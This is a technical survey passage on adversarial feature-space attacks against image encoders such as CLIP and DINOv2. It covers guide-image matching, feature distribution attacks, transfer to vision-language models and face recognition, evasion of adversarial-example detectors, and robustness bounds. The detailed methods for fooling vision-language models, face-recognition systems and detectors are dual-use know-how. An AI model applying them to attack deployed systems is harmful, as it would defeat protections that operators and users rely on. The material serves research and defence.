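An image's features don't have to match the guide's exactly for its label to change. The bound that Nern and colleagues proved for linear heads also applies when the guide is the starting point. In the two-dimensional example, the head predicts class y for the guide's features, (2, −1), and no displacement below 0.4 can change that. Any image whose features are less than 0.4 from (2, −1) therefore gets the label y too. An image in class j with features (−2, 0) starts 4.12 away from the guide. If its features move straight towards the guide's, the label changes three-quarters of the way there. A closer match matters when the attacker wants to fool other heads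 as well, and an exact match, or collision, would fool all of them.

### The original experiment

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced this attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They mostly attacked CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier similar to AlexNet, at the last layer before the class scores, which has 4,096 features. They usually limited the perturbation to 10/255 in the L-infinity norm, and computed it with L-BFGS, a slower optimiser than PGD.

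CaffeNet assigned the attacked image to the guide's class in 95 of 100 random image pairs, and never to its original class. Five other networks assigned attacked images to the guide's class 97 to 100 percent of the time.

The attack worked much better on late layers than on early ones. At CaffeNet's last layer before the scores, it removed on average 68 percent of the distance between the original image's features and the guide's with a budget of 5/255, and 88 percent with 10/255. At the second convolutional layer, it removed 21 and 34 percent with the same budgets, and only 55 percent even with 25/255.

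The attack also worked on untrained networks. With random orthonormal weights, a budget of 10/255 again removed 88 percent of the distance at the late layer. Patterns learned from data therefore can't be the only reason features are so easy to steer, although an untrained network's features carry little information about what an image shows.

For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the attack had to change the image so much that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at the same late layer after the network was trained further on photographs sorted by style. Other networks misclassified 54 percent of the attacked images on average, but rarely as the guide's class.

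### Do the attacked features look like ordinary ones?

Sabour and colleagues compared the attacked features with those of real photographs in several ways, the simplest of which was to look at nearest neighbours. In 71 of 100 pairs on CaffeNet, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images, and in 95 they shared at least two. The attacked image was also typically much closer to the guide than real images of that class are to their own nearest neighbours.

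They then tested whether the attacked features fit the local pattern around the guide. They fitted a normal distribution to the features of 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and centred it on the guide. Attacked images were about as probable under this distribution as real images from the same neighbourhood. A second test, which compared the directions from each point to its neighbours, gave similar results.

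These tests are partly circular, because the attack puts the features very close to the guide and both tests measure how well a point fits into the guide's neighbourhood. Random points at the same distance from the guide would have been a useful comparison. Still, label attacks did worse on the same kind of test, with features that fitted poorly into the neighbourhood of the nearest real image. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that label attacks produce features that are unusual for the predicted class.

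Label attacks also preserved more of the original image's processing than feature attacks did. At the late layer, of all the units active for either the original or the attacked image, 39 percent were active for both under a label attack, compared with 12 percent under a feature attack. In the first layer, the overlap was 94 percent for label attacks and 78 percent for feature attacks, so even a feature attack leaves most of the early processing unchanged.

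### Imitating any feature vector

The target doesn't have to come from a single photograph. Layerwise origin-target synthesis, which Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) describe in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, accepts any vector t and follows the gradient of

½ ‖t − g_l(x)‖².

In each round, the attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and subtracts the result from the image, so the most affected colour value changes by one step out of 255. It stops when the features are close enough to the target t, or after 500 rounds, and sets no fixed limit on the total change to the image. The target could be an average over many photographs or, for an encoder like CLIP, the vector of a text.

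Rozsa and colleagues attacked face recognition by targeting averaged features. Many face recognition systems store one feature vector per person, averaged over several photographs, and accept a new photograph if its features are close enough to the stored vector. They altered photographs of 12 people to imitate each of the 2,622 people the network VGG Face can identify. With a threshold that wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000, every attempt succeeded. When VGG Face's own classifier identified the faces instead, about 98 percent of attempts succeeded, and the changes were usually slightly more visible.

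This comparison doesn't prove that distance-based recognition is always the weaker design, because the two attacks have different requirements. An image has to score higher for the target person than for everyone else to fool the classifier, but it only has to pass a threshold to fool the distance-based system. A stricter threshold would make the second attack harder.

A later experiment suggests that label attacks are a poor way to fool these systems. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) altered faces to match the features of a guide image, then compared them with photographs of the person in that image. At the smallest budget, the share of pairs the system accepted as the same person rose from 4 to 93 percent. The altered faces' features were also closer to that person's average features than after label attacks, which only have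 to cross a decision boundary.

### Aiming for a class

An attacker who wants the label "fire engine" doesn't care which fire engine the features resemble, so a single guide image can be a poor target, especially when the attack has to transfer to another network.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) adapted the guide-image objective to make attacks transfer between networks in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their Activation Attack searches a small library of target-class images and picks as its guide the one whose features are farthest from the original image's. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.07 (about 18/255), attacks built on a DenseNet-121 made a ResNet-50 predict the target class 32.6 percentage points more often than the best label attack did.

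In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that the method did poorly on ImageNet, with a targeted success rate of 1.8 percent between the same two designs. They attribute this to the distance measure. A convolutional layer's features keep their positions, so the straight-line distance between the features of a dog on the left and the same dog on the right is large. When they instead matched statistics of the features that ignore position, the rate rose only to 6.1 percent, so position explains only part of the difficulty.

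*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the guide with a model of the whole class. This feature distribution attack is unrelated to the Feature Disruptive Attack, although both go by the abbreviation FDA. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer l of the surrogate and a target class c.
2. Run labelled training images through the surrogate as far as layer l.
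3. Train a small auxiliary network on these features to estimate p(c | g_l(x)), the probability that they come from an image of class c.
4. Keep both networks fixed and adjust the image to maximise p(c | g_l(x + δ)).

The best version also rewards movement away from the original features:

maximise p(c | g_l(x + δ)) + η ‖g_l(x + δ) − g_l(x)‖ / ‖g_l(x)‖,

where η sets the weight of the second term. The table shows how often the attacked network predicted the chosen ImageNet class, with a budget of 16/255.

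| Attack | Built on DenseNet-121, tested on ResNet-50 | Built on ResNet-50, tested on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| label attack with momentum | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| feature distribution attack | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| the same, plus movement away from the original | 30.9% | 24.3% |

Using auxiliary networks takes more work than using a guide image, because each combination of layer and class needs its own network. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 1,000 networks for a single layer.

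### Why middle layers often transfer best

The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The best layers were the 12th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and the 42nd of DenseNet-121's 58 dense layers, so "middle" here means about three-quarters of the way through. For a given surrogate, the same layer worked best whichever network received the images, so an attacker can find it by testing on two networks of their own.

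Inkawhich and colleagues used the auxiliary networks to investigate why attacks work better at some layers than at others. Attacks on early layers made the features there resemble the target class, but the resemblance faded in later layers. These attacks still caused many errors, but not the intended ones. Attacks on the last layers had a strong effect at the end of the surrogate but a weaker one in other networks. Attacks on the best layer raised the target class's probability throughout both the surrogate and the attacked network.

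Their explanation is that the best layer already represents the classes but hasn't yet adapted that representation to one network's way of producing scores. They found that the auxiliary networks' predictions began to agree much more closely with the surrogate's final output just after the best layer. This evidence is a correlation in three convolutional networks, and one of them, VGG-19, was a poor surrogate at every layer, with an average success rate of at most 2.3 percent.

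An attack can target several layers at once, as in a follow-up by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*. When attacks built on ResNet-50 were transferred to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 19.4 percent with one layer and 38.6 percent with five. Adding the ordinary loss on the class scores raised it to 57.9 percent, so the best attack targeted both features and labels. None of the networks had any defence.

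The feature distribution attack also has an untargeted version, which minimises the probability of the image's own class, p(y | g_l(x + δ)), usually with the same reward for movement. With a budget of 8/255, it made VGG-19 misclassify 79 percent of images on average, 27 points more than the best label attack. But without the reward for movement, it often did worse than a label attack, and with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, rewarding movement alone worked slightly better than combining the two objectives. The auxiliary network seems to help much more in targeted attacks.

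### How targeted and untargeted objectives differ

| | Untargeted feature attack | Targeted feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | the encoder, or a surrogate, up to layer l | the same, plus a guide image, a feature vector or labelled images of the target class |
| What the attack optimises | usually the distance from the clean features, which should be large | the distance to the chosen features, which should be small, or the target class's probability |
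| What success means | later layers or heads can no longer use the features properly | later layers or heads treat the image like the chosen image or class |

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ mainly in where the features end up. The basic untargeted objective does not keep them in a region that real images occupy. Dispersion reduction, for example, would ideally make all of a layer's values equal, which an ordinary photograph is unlikely to do. With a guide image, the target is the features of a real image. If the attack reaches that target, the features can look normal to a detector, a component meant to recognise and reject attacked inputs. If it stops halfway, as it often does in early layers, the features may be a mixture that no real image would produce.

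### Getting past a detector

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used feature matching against several defences, including GBZ, a generative classifier from a 2019 paper by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma. For CIFAR-10 images, GBZ takes features from a VGG network and scores each class by how well a model of that class accounts for them. A detector then rejects the image if the resulting class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class.

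The defence combines several networks with random sampling, so it is hard to attack as a whole. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's measure of unusualness, without success. They then matched the class scores that one of the defence's networks produced for a clean image of another class. With a budget of 8/255, this fooled the classifier and the detector at once in 99 percent of cases. Matching the VGG features instead worked every time. Everything after the VGG network then received almost the same input as it would for a clean image, so the attacker could ignore how the rest of the defence worked.

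However, the detector was already weak. An ordinary label attack on the most important part of the score had reduced accuracy below 5 percent, and the detector caught only 10 percent of the attacked images.

*The Odds are Odd*, a defence from 2019, detects attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the class scores change too much. It can catch PGD, which tends to produce images with abnormally high confidence, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, which produce images abnormally close to a decision boundary. An attack that matches the class scores of an ordinary image avoids both abnormalities, and the detector caught only 10 to 17 percent of these attacked images, depending on its settings. Some detections are expected, because two images with the same scores can still respond differently to noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector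 caught none.

Massoli and colleagues found what looks like the opposite with faces. Their detector measured, in 16 blocks of the network, how far an image's features were from each person's typical features. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.98 for targeted feature attacks and 0.70 for untargeted ones.

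Two details help explain this. The untargeted attacks stopped as soon as the system named the wrong person, so the features hadn't moved far. The targeted attacks matched the guide only in the final features, while the detector also used earlier layers, where attacked images keep more of their original features. Matching features at one layer hides an attack only from detectors that use no earlier layers. An attacker who knew about this detector could try to match the earlier layers too, but the CaffeNet results suggest this would take a much larger budget.

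The success of feature matching also depends on how easily an attacker can change the encoder's output. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks made it hard to match the class scores of an image from another class. They expect their attack on *The Odds are Odd* to fail if the defence uses such a network.

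## What happens to systems that share an attacked encoder?

One altered image can make every system that shares an encoder fail, even if the systems do different jobs. Suppose three companies each add their own head to the same frozen encoder g. Head h₁ labels photographs, h₂ outlines objects and h₃ writes captions. All three heads take g(x) as input, so an attack that displaces g(x) changes what each of them receives. The attacker doesn't need to know what any of the heads do. A label attack would need access to each head and usually a separate perturbation for each one.

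Attackers can often guess which encoder a system uses. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) uses download figures from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, to show that a few CLIP models were far more popular than the rest. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) concludes that an attack on a known open encoder threatens every system that relies on it. A fix to the encoder doesn't carry over to those systems as easily as an attack does. Google's vision-language model PaliGemma, for example, contains a frozen SigLIP encoder, and according to *Dithering Defense*, adversarially training that encoder would mean retraining the whole model.

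But a displacement doesn't guarantee failure, so researchers have to measure how much damage each system suffers.

### Rejection and confidence

A general-purpose encoder can represent many things that a particular task doesn't cover. If a pet-breed classifier receives a photograph of a lorry, CLIP's features may describe the lorry well, but the head can still only output a breed. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore expect such systems to include a detector that rejects unfamiliar images. A common type turns the class scores into probabilities and rejects the image if the highest probability is too low.

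Suppose the classes are aeroplane, train, dog and cat. A clear photograph of a dog might get 85 percent for "dog" and 5 percent for each of the others. If an attack moves the features until they resemble all four classes equally, each gets 25 percent and the detector rejects the photograph. The label, the confidence and the decision to reject all come from the same features, so an attack on the features can change all three.

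Their first attack tries to get ordinary images rejected by minimising the cosine similarity between each image's clean and attacked features. They tested it on CLIP models used as zero-shot classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a detector set to accept 95 percent of clean images. The large CLIP model in the table is a ViT-H/14.

| Attack built on | Tested on | Pet breeds: accuracy | Pet breeds: rejected | 100 ImageNet classes: accuracy | 100 ImageNet classes: rejected |
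|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | large CLIP model | 92.0% | 5% | 91.2% | 5% |
| large CLIP model | the same model | 0.2% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 85.3% |
| large CLIP model | other CLIP models, average | 16.4% | 89.8% | 26.6% | 54.5% |
| large and small CLIP models | other CLIP models, average | 7.9% | 96.2% | 15.3% | 66.6% |

Random noise of the same size had little effect. To see what the attacked features represented, Inkawhich and colleagues used a tool that searches for text that matches an image's CLIP features. It described an attacked image of a salamander as a painting of a cat, and one of a train as luggage. More often, the description kept roughly the same subject, though some became vaguer, such as "sandwich" for a hamburger. Features can therefore become useless for a narrow task without representing a completely different object.

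The attack also transferred from CLIP to encoders trained in other ways. The next table shows results on pet breeds for attacks built on the same two CLIP models. SWAG is an encoder trained on loosely labelled images. A nearest-neighbour head labels an image by finding the training images with the most similar features.

| Target encoder | Head | Accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | linear probe | 38.1% | 79.2% |
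| DINOv2 | nearest neighbours | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| SWAG | linear probe | 11.0% | 91.5% |
| SWAG | nearest neighbours | 11.6% | 76.7% |

Changing the head hardly affected accuracy but considerably affected rejection. The choice of surrogate mattered more. Attacks built on a smaller DINOv2 model reduced the linear probe's accuracy on DINOv2 to 3.2 percent, while attacks built on SWAG left it at 70.3 percent.

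The second attack tries to get a meaningless image accepted. It starts from random noise x and moves its features towards the text vector T(y) of a class name y:

maximise cos(g(x + δ), T(y)) − λ cos(g(x + δ), g(x)).

Here cos is the cosine similarity. The second term rewards movement away from the original noise, which helps the attack transfer. The attacker needs to know only one class name. On a CLIP model used to build the attack, every image got the chosen label and passed the detector. Almost all also scored higher than real photographs on the detector's measure of familiarity. On a CLIP model that the attacker hadn't used, 77.8 percent got the chosen pet breed and 69.4 percent passed the detector. With 20 ImageNet classes, the figures were 94.0 and 82.6 percent. A person would see at once that these images aren't photographs, so the attack matters mainly where nobody looks at them.

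### Segmentation, detection, captions and questions

Hu and colleagues tested how far the damage spreads across tasks. Their patch-by-patch cosine attack, called patch representation misalignment, solves

minimise Σ_l Σ_p cos(f_{l,p}(x + δ), f_{l,p}(x)) over all δ of size at most ε,

where f_{l,p} is the vector for patch p at layer l. The sum covers every layer and, in a transformer, also the class token. This is useful when the target is unknown, because some systems take features from intermediate layers and many use the patch vectors instead of the class token. On one segmentation model, which outlines objects, the full attack reduced the score from 46.2 to 4.2. Attacking a single middle layer reduced it to 10.2, and attacking only the class tokens reduced it to 22.2.

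They attacked more than 20 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For comparison, they adapted dispersion reduction and neural representation distortion to cover all layers. The table shows typical results for attacks built on a small CLIP transformer. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Target model and task | Clean | Dispersion reduction | Neural representation distortion | Patch misalignment |
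|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | 54.1 | 49.1 | 34.3 | 6.1 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation | 57.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 24.8 |
| Detic, detecting classes not seen in training | 27.8 | 25.7 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| LLaVA, captions (CIDEr) | 106.9 | 105.0 | 101.1 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA, questions | 54.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 37.6 |

Knowing the head would have given the attacker little advantage in segmentation. A label attack with full access to SAN reduced its score to 7.1, doing slightly less damage than the attack that used only a public encoder. The same label attack reduced the score of DeOP, another segmentation model, only from 48.7 to 37.2, while patch misalignment reduced it to 5.7.

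The version of SAN in the table uses the same encoder design as the surrogate. This version of FC-CLIP uses a convolutional network and LLaVA uses a larger transformer, but their performance still dropped a lot. Two segmentation models built on small transformers even did slightly worse under attacks built on a convolutional CLIP encoder than under attacks built on a transformer like their own.

An encoder's training may matter more than its design in determining whether an attack transfers. When Hu and colleagues replaced the surrogate with a transformer of the same design, but trained to classify ImageNet images, the segmentation model that had fallen to 4.2 kept a score of 24.4. Cosine similarity's advantage over L2 distance on that model also shrank from 23 to 11 points. This supports the idea that direction matters more in CLIP's features because its training compares directions.

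Question answering was the least affected task, with models keeping an average of 67 percent of their clean accuracy under the strongest attack. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models partly guess from the wording of the question. In line with this, Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's average attention to the user's text was higher when answering questions (0.47) than when writing captions (0.35), while its attention to the image was slightly lower (0.08 versus 0.10).

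### From the encoder into a language model

In a vision-language model, the displacement first has to pass through the projector. Mei and colleagues prove that it can't disappear there if the projector is a single matrix W whose smallest singular value σ is above zero. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks different directions, so a displacement d satisfies

‖Wd‖ ≥ σ‖d‖.

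If σ is 0.5 and the patch vectors move by 10, the language model's input moves by at least 5. This doesn't prove that the answer changes.

Attacking only the CLIP encoder, with a budget of 4/255, reduced the average CIDEr score of three vision-language models from 104.8 to 5.8. Their average accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 33.3 to 8.1 percent. For LLaVA-1.5, the encoder attack reduced CIDEr to 7.1 and accuracy on the text questions to 10.1 percent, while an attack on the whole model reduced them to 3.1 and zero. Access to the rest of the model therefore still helps an attacker on the text questions.

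### Attacks on attention

A transformer layer updates each patch's vector with a weighted average of information from all the patches. The weights, called attention, determine which parts of the picture influence one another. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack these weights directly. With A_h,i,j for the weight that patch i gives to patch j in attention head h (a parallel set of weights, unrelated to the prediction head), the attack minimises

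Σ_h (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j A_h,i,j(x) · A_h,i,j(x + δ),

where n is the number of patches. The sum is small when patches that received a lot of attention in the clean image receive little in the attacked one. A second term is meant to move the features away from their clean values. The published formula adds the L2 distance to a loss that the attack minimises, which would keep the features close together, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

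The table compares the two parts of the attack with a budget of 8/255. The captions come from BLIP-2, which uses a CLIP encoder, and the other two tasks use DINOv2. For depth, a higher number means a larger error.

| Task | Clean | Attack on features | Attack on attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captions (CIDEr) | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| segmentation | 45.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| depth error | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

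Attacking attention did more damage than attacking the features in all three tasks. In zero-shot classification with CLIP, attacking the features was slightly more effective, leaving 0.1 percent accuracy compared with 1.0 percent. Silva and colleagues suggest that captions, outlines and depth depend on relations between parts of the picture, while classification depends on one overall description. An attack designed for depth estimation caused an error of 2.74, about twice the error their attack caused, so ignoring the task does make an attack weaker there.

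*VIP* (2025) protects privacy by changing the attention weights in a vision-language model's encoder to block information from chosen regions of a picture. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. An adversarial patch in the corner of the image drew much of the model's attention to itself and away from the important objects, while a patch of random noise hardly changed it.

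### When the target uses another encoder

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains transfer by comparing gradients. Let u be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the surrogate and v the gradient of the corresponding objective on the target. With an L2 budget of ε, the best small perturbation for the surrogate is εu/‖u‖. It raises the target's objective by about

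ε‖v‖ cos(u, v).

If the cosine similarity of the two gradients is 0.1, the perturbation has a tenth of the effect of one built directly on the target. If it is 0, the perturbation has no effect to a first approximation.

In several experiments, attacks succeeded less often on models other than the one they were built for. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes attacks on shopping agents, which use a vision-language model to choose products. In a preliminary test, attacks built for CLIP succeeded 82 percent of the time on CLIP, 52 percent on EVA-CLIP, 45 percent on SigLIP and 39 percent on InternViT. Silva and colleagues found even weaker transfer in a task that matches images with captions. Their attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on the CLIP model used to build it, but only 2 to 6 percent of the time on two other vision-language models and a convolutional CLIP encoder.

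Studies disagree on how well attacks transfer to DINOv2. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images and found that attacks transferred between CLIP and another encoder, Swin, about 56 percent of the time, but to DINOv2 only 8 to 10 percent of the time. Inkawhich and colleagues transferred attacks from CLIP to DINOv2 much more successfully, but they used a different task, a large budget and two surrogates combined. The studies therefore don't give a single transfer rate between CLIP and DINOv2.

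Attacks built on one CLIP encoder can transfer poorly even to another CLIP encoder. Mei and colleagues built attacks on OpenAI's CLIP with a budget of 16/255 and tried them on Qwen-VL, which uses a much larger CLIP encoder. Its CIDEr score, a measure of caption quality, fell only from 138.5 to 131.2. Attacks built on an adversarially trained version of OpenAI's CLIP reduced it to 101.4. On MiniGPT-4, attacks built on the ordinary CLIP reduced the score from 96.7 to 55.2, while those built on the adversarially trained version reduced it to 8.9. Mei and colleagues argue that fooling a robust encoder requires larger changes to the image's meaning, which then affect other encoders too.

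Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide transfer to a vision-language model into two steps. The perturbation must displace the target encoder's features, and that displacement must then change the language model's output. They suspected that transfer fails because models rely on different parts of a picture, so they compared the 20 percent of patches that each model weighted most heavily. The overlap, measured as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.156 for SigLIP and CLIP and 0.112 for CLIP and LLaVA. Two random selections would give about 0.11, so CLIP and LLaVA agreed no more than chance would predict. Yet LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and attacks on that encoder ruin LLaVA's captions, so different attention maps can't fully explain failed transfer.

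The paper's attack concentrates the perturbation on regions that match a description of the image. Using three CLIP surrogates, it made GPT-5.4 describe images wrongly in 81.7 percent of cases, compared with 63.7 percent for the best earlier attack. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 66.8 and 58.5 percent. The comparison may favour the new attack, because its budget of 8/255 is an average over the image and the published formula allows larger changes in the matching regions.

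Making a model describe a specific different picture is harder, because the perturbation must move the features of an encoder the attacker has never seen toward those of that picture. The attacks by Shahgir and colleagues on large commercial systems were of this kind. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) try to improve transfer by matching groups of patch vectors as well as the overall image vector. Their method relaxes the matching when a group has no good counterpart in the target picture, because a forced match could exploit a chance similarity in one surrogate that other encoders don't share.

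### After fine-tuning

Some developers train the encoder further on their own data, which changes its weights. If this fine-tuning moves the features of both the clean and the attacked image by at most r, the triangle inequality gives

displacement after fine-tuning ≥ displacement before − 2r.

If r is 3, an attack that moved the features by 10 will still move them by at least 4. If r is 5 or more, the inequality gives no guarantee. Attacks should therefore work better when the original displacement is large and the fine-tuning is light.

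Training a new head can defeat an attack even if the encoder stays frozen, because the decision boundaries move. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore tries to move features far from their original class instead of just across a boundary. It creates a single visible patch that can be added to any image, and tests it on classification and on matching images with texts. In the matching task, an attacked photograph of a dog might move into the "cat" region among images but still lie closest to texts about dogs, so the attack also aims to disrupt the relations between neighbouring images in feature space.

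In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuned encoders directly. They built attacks on the original public transformers by minimising the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked patch vectors, with a budget of 10/255. They then tried the attacks on versions fine-tuned for ten other datasets, and the average success rate was above 90 percent. The attacks that reduced the similarity most on the original encoder also tended to succeed most often after fine-tuning, as the inequality would suggest.

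The best layer to attack depended on how the original encoder was trained. It was one of the first three layers for an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, one of the middle layers for DINO, and one of the last two for an encoder trained with labels. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, left models less vulnerable than methods that freeze the original weights and train small added modules.

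## What does it mean for an encoder to be robust?

An encoder is robust if its features stay useful for a task and change little under every allowed perturbation. Stability alone isn't enough. An encoder that outputs the same 512 numbers for every image is perfectly stable, but no head could use them to tell a panda from a gibbon.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) rules out constant encoders by requiring features to vary across the data. But a feature that varies isn't necessarily useful. Suppose an encoder's only feature is the image's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. This feature varies a lot between photographs, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change it by at most about 0.03. It might help to tell day from night, but it is nearly worthless for identifying animals. Usefulness depends on the task, and the simplest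 way to measure it is the accuracy of a linear probe.

A feature displacement is small only relative to something else, such as the distance between classes or the displacement needed to change a head's prediction. Dividing all the features by ten makes every displacement ten times smaller, but a head with weights ten times larger would then produce exactly the same scores and be just as easy to fool. Robustness also depends on the kind of images, as well as the norm and the budget, because an encoder can be stable on photographs like its training images and unstable on others.

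### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern and colleagues measure stability with the adversarial sensitivity score. For n images, it is

AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖.

One finds the farthest that any allowed perturbation can move each image's features, then averages these distances over the images. Like an untargeted feature attack, this requires no labels or head.

An average can hide a few very unstable images. If the largest displacement is 0.1 for nine images and 10 for the tenth, the score is 1.09, which describes none of them. Garg and colleagues' definition counts failures instead. A feature is (ε, δ, γ)-robust if perturbations of size ε can change it by δ or more for at most a share γ of inputs. (Here δ is a change in the feature, not in the image.)

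Dividing the score by the budget ε gives a lower limit on the encoder's average local Lipschitz constant. This is because, if the constant is Lᵢ around image xᵢ, the features can move by at most Lᵢε. For example, a score of 0.98 with a budget of 8/255 means that the constant averages at least 31. A low score doesn't imply a low constant, though, because the features could rise and fall steeply within the budget without moving far from their original values.

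### From the score to the loss

Theorem 1 of Nern and colleagues uses the score to limit the damage an attack can do to a linear head. Let 𝓛 be the expected loss on clean images and 𝓛_adv the expected loss when every image receives its worst allowed perturbation. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of the n images,

𝓛_adv − 𝓛 ≤ L(W) · C₁ · AS + C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n).

- C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how much the loss can rise when the scores change. For the usual classification loss it is 2, if we measure the change in the scores by the largest change in any one of them. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by one unit while its rivals' scores rise by one.
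- L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For the same loss, it is the length of the longest weight list.
- C₂ is an upper limit on the loss. The term that contains it allows for the error from using a sample of images. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, this term is about 0.014 · C₂.

If the encoder is stable and the head's weights are small, an attack can't raise the average loss by much. Including the weights in this bound also keeps it from depending on the scale of the features, because dividing the features by ten and multiplying the weights by ten leaves it unchanged.

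The proof has four steps.

1. For each image, let Dᵢ be the increase in loss under the worst perturbation. It lies between 0 and C₂. If the images are independent and the network was fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of the Dᵢ is likely to be from its expected value. This gives the sampling term.
2. Each Dᵢ is at most C₁ times the change in the scores.
3. The score of class c changes by W_c · d, where d is the change in the features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖W_c‖ ‖d‖, so no score changes by more than L(W) ‖d‖.
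4. The perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the features farthest, but its displacement can't exceed the maximum. Averaging these maxima over the images gives the score.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how much the bound can overestimate the rise in loss. The head's weight lists were (3, 4) and (0, 0), and class y led by 2. If an attack can move the features by 0.1, the bound allows the loss to rise by 5 · 2 · 0.1 = 1. But even in the most harmful direction, a displacement of 0.1 only reduces the margin from 2 to 1.5, which raises the loss by about 0.07. The bound is much larger because it allows for both classes' scores moving and uses the steepest rate at which the loss can rise. In this example, class j's score never moves, and the loss is nearly flat because the classifier is confident.

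### How loose the bound is in practice

Nern and colleagues tested the theorem with two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They trained linear heads for three tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes such as forests and streets). The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The score should exceed the scaled loss gap in the table, which is the increase in loss divided by L(W) · C₁.

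| Encoder | Task | Scaled loss gap | Score | Score ÷ gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 12 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | clothes | 0.09 | 2.11 | 23 | 84% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | scenes | 0.08 | 1.05 | 13 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 14 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | clothes | 2.33 | 53.2 | 23 | 87% | 0% |
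| ImageNet | scenes | 0.05 | 2.75 | 55 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The bound held every time, as expected for a proved theorem, but the score was roughly 12 to 55 times the scaled gap. For CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, the bound allows the loss to rise by 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so a limit of 8.6 guarantees nothing useful. The condition for a stable label was also very conservative. Only 13 percent of the CIFAR-10 images met it, although 42 percent were classified correctly under attack.

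A high score doesn't prove that a classifier is vulnerable either, but it can be a sign that robustness won't carry over to new images. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on the scenes, where the classifier remained robust. The score was far higher on CIFAR-10 and the clothes, where robustness collapsed. Blurring the CIFAR-100 images had a smaller effect in the same direction, raising the CIFAR-100 encoder's score from 0.84 to 1.20 and lowering robust accuracy from 46.8 to 35.5 percent.

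Smaller differences in the score are harder to interpret. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the clothing images had twice the score of CIFAR-10 but higher robust accuracy. When Nern and colleagues used the ImageNet encoder and enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256, the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, but robust accuracy rose from 16 to 57 percent. Scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable because the encoders' features may have different scales.

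The theorem also gives a reason to penalise large weights in the head. For a CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 encoder, a penalty reduced the length of the longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss gap from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller gap is weak evidence of better protection, because halving all of a head's weights can shrink the gap without changing any predicted label.

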